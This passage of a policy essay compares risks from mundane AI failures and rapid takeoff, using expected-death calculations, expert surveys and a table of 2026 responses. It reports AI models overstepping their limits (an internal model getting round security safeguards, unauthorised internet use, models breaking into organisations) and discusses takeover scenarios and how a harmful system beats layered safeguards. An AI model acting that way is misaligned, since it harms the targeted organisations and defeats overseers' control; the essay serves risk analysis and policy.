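The third premise is quite plausible. A measure that makes failures rarer gives AI more time to improve before the first failure. A company with a good safety record may also attract more money and use it to build stronger systems sooner.

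A simple calculation shows when the argument holds. Suppose a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and this number doubles every year until it reaches 5.12 million in the tenth year, after which the danger ends. The chance of a failure is the same each year, and there is at most one a year. In the middle column below, the first failure shocks people into stopping dangerous AI for good. In the last column, they carry on as before.

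| Chance of failure each year | Expected deaths if the first failure stops dangerous AI | Expected deaths if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.1 million |
| 25% | 283,000 | 2.6 million |
| 10% | 445,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 94,000 | 102,000 |
| 0.5% | 49,000 | 51,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the middle column, moderate safety leads to more expected deaths than very little safety. Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 10 per cent raises expected deaths almost ninefold, because the first failure tends to come later and kill more people. Safety measures have to cut the risk about a hundredfold before expected deaths fall below those in the top row, where the yearly chance is 50 per cent.

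In the last column, the number of lives saved is proportional to the reduction in risk. The second premise is false there, because the world with the earliest and mildest first failure also has the most failures afterwards. A fall puts a climber back on the ground, but an AI accident leaves the chips, software and knowledge in place, so AI development continues from the same point unless people respond.

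The argument against safety therefore holds only if early failures are extremely effective warnings. Anyone who doubts that people will learn from these failures has a strong reason to prevent them.

### The replies in the paper

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Hitting the middle tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas doing damage doesn't take such precision. Even if AI increased safety and danger equally, a brief lapse in safety could be disastrous, and a later lapse would be worse.

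These are good reasons to think near-perfect safety is hard, but the first premise is that failure is certain. If the yearly chance of failure is 0.1 per cent, the chance over ten years is about 1 per cent. We can't rule out a failure rate that low just because it is hard to achieve.

Mitigators expect a failure but try to reduce the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. The paper argues that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that nobody can bring back the dead. It also warns that mitigation might make the timing of failures more variable. With the numbers above, a failure certain to come in year five kills 160,000 people, while one equally likely to come in year four or year six kills 200,000 on average.

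That is a drawback, but mitigation would make up for it if it reduced the harm of each failure by a fifth. Cancelling a login or cutting off network access could easily do more than that, and neither makes an AI system more capable. The authors admit that some measures are hard to fit into their argument. For example, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so a higher climb might end in a milder injury.

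The third group, whom the authors call holists, say we should look beyond the first failure. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Somebody who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack would then be the much larger one on the town. The authors reply that real cases are less certain, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

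This reply assumes that people learn from the smaller disaster. Elsewhere, the paper expresses doubt that people can learn from failures fast enough to keep up with AI. It also argues that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, so considering many climbs changes nothing. That would follow if each climb started from the ground, but the last column of the table shows the results when climbs start higher up.

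Other holists think a bigger first failure would teach people more, since a small one might change nothing while a large one might end dangerous AI development for good. The paper calls this view somewhat naive but concedes that it has no decisive objection. Still others think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final disaster, which the paper considers a dangerous gamble.

The paper's definition of failure also excludes events that kill nobody, so people could learn from thousands of smaller accidents and still prevent the first one that kills 10,000. The AI incidents of 2026 were smaller accidents of this kind.

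### What changed after the incidents of 2026

AI companies and governments took or promised many precautions in 2026, but some were already under way before the summer's incidents.

| Response | Position in early December 2026 | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI | Both governors had signed them in 2025 | Came first |
| Voluntary government review of new models before release | President Trump ordered it in June | Came first |
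| OpenAI's pause in training its most powerful models | Took effect in September | Followed a model's unauthorised use of the internet |
| OpenAI's halt to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Took effect in September | Followed researchers' concerns about the model |
| White House accord on AI safety | Six companies signed in September, with deadlines from 31 December | Covers models that hack other systems |
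| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | Took effect in November | Not a response to an incident, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Announced on 30 November | Intended to slow self-improvement |

OpenAI's pause is the clearest case of a failure leading to a precaution. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the pause came after an internal model got round security safeguards. OpenAI also gave up a planned release when it halted GPT-6.1 Astra. But neither step ended the development of stronger models, and OpenAI has since assessed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

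Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November until at least January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. Amodei said the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time".

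The incidents may have influenced the decision even if no single one caused it. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations, and Amodei first called for a slower pace in September. But he was already worried about how slowly government moves before the Hugging Face attack. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

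Anthropic had made some of its changes before announcing them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. The company had also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and was training sensitive models on isolated computers. These measures would help against mundane failures as well as theft. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so Anthropic will make up some of the lost time.

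The six-week delay is about a third of the doubling time if capability doubles every four months. Amodei calls it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he promised to extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as a disaster.

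Anthropic's 14-day wait is a precaution against takeoff. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait two weeks before using it in research to make later models more capable. This adds about 12 per cent to the time if a new generation takes four months, but doubles it if a generation takes two weeks, so the wait has little effect now and would have much more in a takeoff. It also limits Anthropic to about 26 generations a year. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, which would allow between four and six.

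For now, the rule applies to only one company, which can change it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but they had not yet adopted any.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of Anthropic's larger strategy. Anthropic hopes to pull its competitors towards better practices by showing that careful development is possible. Mowshowitz replies that by competing for the lead it also pulls them towards superintelligence, and he considers even its best practices woefully inadequate. A safety measure that helps a company stay in the race can also help it build more capable AI. The delay works differently, since it slows that progress while engineers work on safeguards.

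The government's response consists mostly of promises. The White House accord of 29 September asks each company for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force or penalties and no federal agency supervises it. The accord's language about models that gain access to systems in unintended ways suggests that the summer's incidents influenced it. But the government was already worried about the hacking abilities of new models before those incidents. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) gives this worry as the apparent reason for the June order on reviewing models before release, but describes the later accord as a move towards lighter regulation.

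According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies promised on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. None of these deadlines had passed in early December, so nobody could yet judge whether the accord had made AI safer.

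Federal regulators may put more pressure on the companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several of them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links the increased pressure to the summer's break-ins. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The break-ins may not have prompted the investigation, but may have given investigators more to examine.

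Federal law still did not require any of these precautions. Amodei wants a law that would make companies assess risks before training a model, submit to outside testing and slow down if safety falls behind. He and Mowshowitz think states should remain free to go further, while their opponents want federal law to override state rules. If Congress overrode those rules without passing strong ones of its own, the country could end up with weaker legal protection than it had before the incidents.

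## How to weigh the two risks against each other

Nobody can pay for every precaution at once. A government might have to choose between drills that teach hospital staff to work without their software and a team of inspectors inside AI companies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contrasts an earlier work that recommends making catastrophe from superintelligence a major research priority with another that recommends putting resources elsewhere first.

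A common way to compare such risks is by expected loss, which is the chance of each disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

### Expected deaths

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Invented case | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI accident | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| A takeoff that ends in extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion | 8 million |
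| Accumulating failures that end in extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion | 8 million |

The takeoff is 100 times less likely than the accident, but its expected loss is 800 times as large. Its expected loss remains larger as long as the chance of such a takeoff is above 1 in 800,000, so a person can be very sceptical about takeoff and still rank it above the accident.

That ranking disappears in the bottom row. If many ordinary failures could also add up to extinction, as Kasirzadeh argues, and the chance is also 1 in 1,000, the two risks are equal except for the single accident, which makes a difference of about 0.1 per cent. For takeoff to remain at least ten times as large a risk, the chance of extinction through accumulating failures has to be about 1 in 10,000 or lower. The argument from expected loss therefore supports treating takeoff as the greater risk only for people who already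 think that mundane failures almost never end in extinction.

That is a disagreement about what will happen rather than what matters, as is usual in the podcast arguments about existential risk that Koçak and colleagues studied.

### The probabilities are guesses

Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly from past accidents, but there are no past takeoffs to count. People's guesses also depend heavily on how they are asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a survey on human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and were shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. With 8 billion people alive, the first answer implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. The expected deaths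 from the accident in the table fall between these figures, so the wording of a question could change which risk ranks higher.

Expert estimates vary almost as much. A commenter under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the results of a forecasting tournament. Specialists and experienced forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the estimates ranged from about 1 in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th. The low end is close to the break-even point of 1 in 800,000, so most of these forecasters would rank AI extinction above the accident. But their estimates cover every route to extinction, including slow ones.

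Breaking a guess into parts can improve it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method that engineers use for hazards such as nuclear plants. Assessors must write down the steps by which a system could lead to harm, so that others can challenge each one. But the steps still need numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the chance of an AI catastrophe into four probabilities and reports no known expert estimates for any of them. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81.

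Uncertainty is also a poor reason to treat a risk as negligible. Suppose someone can't decide whether the chance of a fatal takeoff is 1 per cent or practically zero. To rank the accident higher, they must put the odds of 1 per cent being right below 1 in 8,000. Few people could justify that much confidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Severity can swamp everything else

A weakness of the last argument is that it applies to almost any story that ends in extinction. A far-fetched threat with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone has 80,000 expected deaths, eight times as many as the accident. If extinction also counts as the loss of 800 billion future lives, the break-even probability drops to about 1 in 80 million. A government that followed this method strictly would stop funding hospitals and spend everything on the threats it was least able to test.

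Ignoring all probabilities below some limit, such as 1 in a million, would prevent this, but any limit is arbitrary, and people could get around it by dividing one large risk into thousands of small ones. Extinction really would be that bad, so it is better to demand good reasons for the probability. A detailed account of how a faulty objective passes from one model to the next deserves more weight than a claim that something might kill everyone, made without explaining how.

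People also accept some risk of terrible outcomes in return for benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a chance of catastrophe a well-meaning planner would tolerate for faster economic growth. That question makes sense only if the severity of a catastrophe doesn't automatically outweigh everything else.

We can't use severity to decide whether takeoff or accumulating failures pose the greater risk, since both rows of the table end with the same number of deaths.

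### One risk can raise or lower the other

An accident could change the chance of a fatal takeoff, though the table treats its rows as separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should include AI well below human level. A "risk factor" can leave people less able to deal with something that might destroy humanity, even if it would not destroy humanity itself.

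Suppose the chance of a fatal takeoff is 1 in 1,000 if no accident comes first. If the accident weakens governments so much that this chance doubles, it adds 800,000 expected deaths (10% × 1/1,000 × 8 billion), which is 80 times the direct toll. If the accident instead works as a warning and halves the chance, it prevents 400,000 expected deaths. The indirect effect is much larger than the direct one in both cases, but we don't know whether it would add deaths or prevent them.

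The calculation in the second case is a reason to investigate near misses, not to permit accidents. Taken literally, it makes an accident that kills 100,000 people seem worthwhile, as in the argument about the doomed climber, but people could learn the same lesson by properly investigating a near miss that kills nobody.

The same event can also belong in two rows. If an engineer enters the wrong objective and a takeoff carries it into ever more capable systems, the disaster is both a mundane failure and a takeoff, so adding the rows would count it twice. Analysts can deal with this by estimating the chance of a fatal takeoff separately with and without the accident, but they then have more numbers to guess.

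### How much the same effort achieves

A government deciding what to spend needs to know how many deaths the money would prevent, which differs from the size of each risk. Suppose a certain budget would halve the risk of the accident, saving 5,000 expected lives. The same money would save as many expected lives from takeoff if it cut that risk by 1 part in 1,600, or about 0.06 per cent. Nobody could check whether a project had achieved that cut, however easy it sounds, whereas a hospital can count its outages before and after.

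If accumulating failures also carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, the choice depends on which risk the budget would reduce by the larger percentage. Removing 2 per cent of the takeoff risk would save 160,000 expected lives, while removing 10 per cent of the accumulative risk would save 800,000.

The best evidence on such reductions is expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years for each of 24 AI risks, once assuming no new measures and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

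| Risk | No new measures | Cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts expected fairly ordinary measures to reduce these risks by roughly 40 to 60 per cent. The differences between the rows are too small to show that one kind of risk is much easier to reduce than another. Saeri and colleagues also point out that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall.

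These percentages look alarming partly because "catastrophic" includes a loss of $100 billion with no deaths. The categories also don't match the two claims. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from criminals, misaligned systems and ordinary malfunctions, and none of the 24 risks is a rapid takeoff.

### What experts have estimated for separate scenarios

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed researchers for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asking how soon AI far better than people would follow human-level AI. The median estimate was a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within 30. A takeoff in days or months would be faster still, so the researchers would presumably have given it a lower chance.

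Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked about routes. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of these explanations was:

- One hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Many systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and fail disastrously once they are capable enough.
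- Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- AI makes a war between humans possible or worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.
- Something else happens.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 per cent for "something else". But the researchers disagreed widely. For each scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, yet 64 per cent of researchers gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answered at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

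The third scenario is the closest to a mundane failure, and respondents rated it about as likely as the sudden takeover, which gives some support for treating the two extinction rows as equal. But the third scenario was defined more broadly, because it required people to permanently lose only "some influence" over the future. Respondents also estimated how likely each scenario was given that a catastrophe had already happened, not how likely a catastrophe is. The scenarios overlap, and Clarke and colleagues recommend using the results only as signposts.

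No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to give separate probabilities for sudden takeover, gradual decline and accident. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports what AI experts named as the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One expert answered that people think the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harm to society, but this answer doesn't include a probability.

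Most surveys ask for one overall estimate of the risk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent. The *Survey of AI safety leaders*, from February 2026, found a median of 25 per cent among 59 attendees of a conference on existential risk. Its critics reasonably object that the organisers invited people who already shared a particular outlook.

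The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to separating the two claims, because it splits the risk by the pace of progress. In May and June 2026 the institute asked experts for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median answers were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
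|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

On these figures, rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely over the century, but slow progress still carries a 2 per cent chance of at least 800 million deaths, which is at least 16 million expected deaths. The "rapid" column describes a world in which AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, which isn't necessarily a takeoff. A takeoff could also happen after 2030 in the "slow" column, so not all of that 2 per cent comes from ordinary failures.

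The experts gave a 62 per cent chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and the second is almost by definition a mundane failure.

### When an ordinary mistake makes up for missing capability

Most AI takeover scenarios require an extremely capable AI because they assume people defend themselves sensibly. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* drops that assumption. In one of its examples, AI systems slightly more capable than humans work with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus. The research is slow, and some of it appears on public blogs. Some people notice but have no power to stop it, and those who could are busy or think the worry is exaggerated.

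The essay's other examples are duller and easier to believe. In one, a ministry tells a company to switch off its safety filters because they make it less competitive. In another, a company refuses to use a technique for aligning its models because it would add 2 per cent to costs. The AI in the virus story has bad goals, which is not a mundane failure, but the people around it make mundane mistakes.

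Such mistakes could help a harmful system as much as a large improvement in its skill. Suppose the system has to get past five independent safeguards and has a 10 per cent chance of beating each. It succeeds in 1 attempt out of 100,000. If people have switched off three of the safeguards to save money, it succeeds in 1 out of 100. To succeed that often against all five, it would need about a 40 per cent chance of beating each one, four times its original chance.

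The commenter who considers extinction much less likely without runaway self-improvement also points out that AI research depends on a lot of things working, so a disaster may stop the research before killing everyone. The commenter imagines bots that are good at breaking into software but bad at writing secure software. Scams and faulty code make the internet almost unusable, people go back to paper and libraries, and factories mostly stop making chips. This failure would be very large but self-limiting, and most people could survive it.

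The objection is persuasive for failures that spread through computers, because those failures damage what AI runs on. It is weaker for the virus, which wouldn't need computers after its release. Even then, a disease could kill most people without reaching every isolated community, and the essay doesn't explain how a moderately capable AI would make one that reached them all. Human mistakes make a catastrophe without a takeoff considerably more plausible, but they add less to the plausibility of extinction.

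Another commenter thinks a period of incompetent AI would lead to something worse, with each new generation causing more chaos until one is barely able to take over. The essay's author also expects superintelligence to be lethal if people survive that long. On this view, low-competence failures come before a takeoff instead of replacing it, and the outcome depends on whether people stop in response to the early damage.

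### Precautions against one risk or both

Some precautions don't require anyone to decide which risk is greater.

| Precaution | Against mundane failures | Against a rapid takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access, and logins that staff can cancel at once | Limits what a faulty agent can damage | Helps until systems can get round it |
| Compulsory reports of serious incidents | Lets other companies fix the same fault | Gives outsiders earlier evidence of dangerous behaviour |
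| Outside evaluators working inside AI companies | Finds faults that staff have learned to ignore | May reveal acceleration that the company hasn't published |
| Staff and equipment to run essential services without AI | Makes it affordable to switch off a faulty system | Helps only while people can still switch systems off |
| Different AI models in different essential services | Stops one fault from disabling them all | Little help against a system that can attack them all |
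| A wait before new models do AI research | Very little | Adds time for correction to every generation |
| A limit on how fast capability may grow | Some extra time for repair | Directly slows the takeoff |

When two risks are about the same size, a measure that works moderately well against both can beat one that works better against only one of them. If each risk has 8 million expected deaths, cutting both by 5 per cent saves 800,000 lives, while cutting only one by 8 per cent saves 640,000. This favours the measures in the top three rows, provided they remain effective as AI becomes more capable. For example, cancelling a login within an hour works well against a confused maintenance agent but poorly against a system that needs only a minute to cause harm.

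MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study by Saeri and colleagues, warns that technical guardrails on AI models may not be enough to fix problems that come from competition, lost jobs or concentrated markets. It also suggests competition policy and worker protections. Those measures apply to the slow, accumulative route to catastrophe but would do little in a takeoff that lasted a few weeks.

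A few precautions also reduce one risk but increase the other. If a power company lets AI find and repair faults without human approval, its blackouts will probably be shorter. But if an AI laboratory lets AI repair its research systems without approval, it removes one of the points where a person might notice a problem and stop a takeoff.
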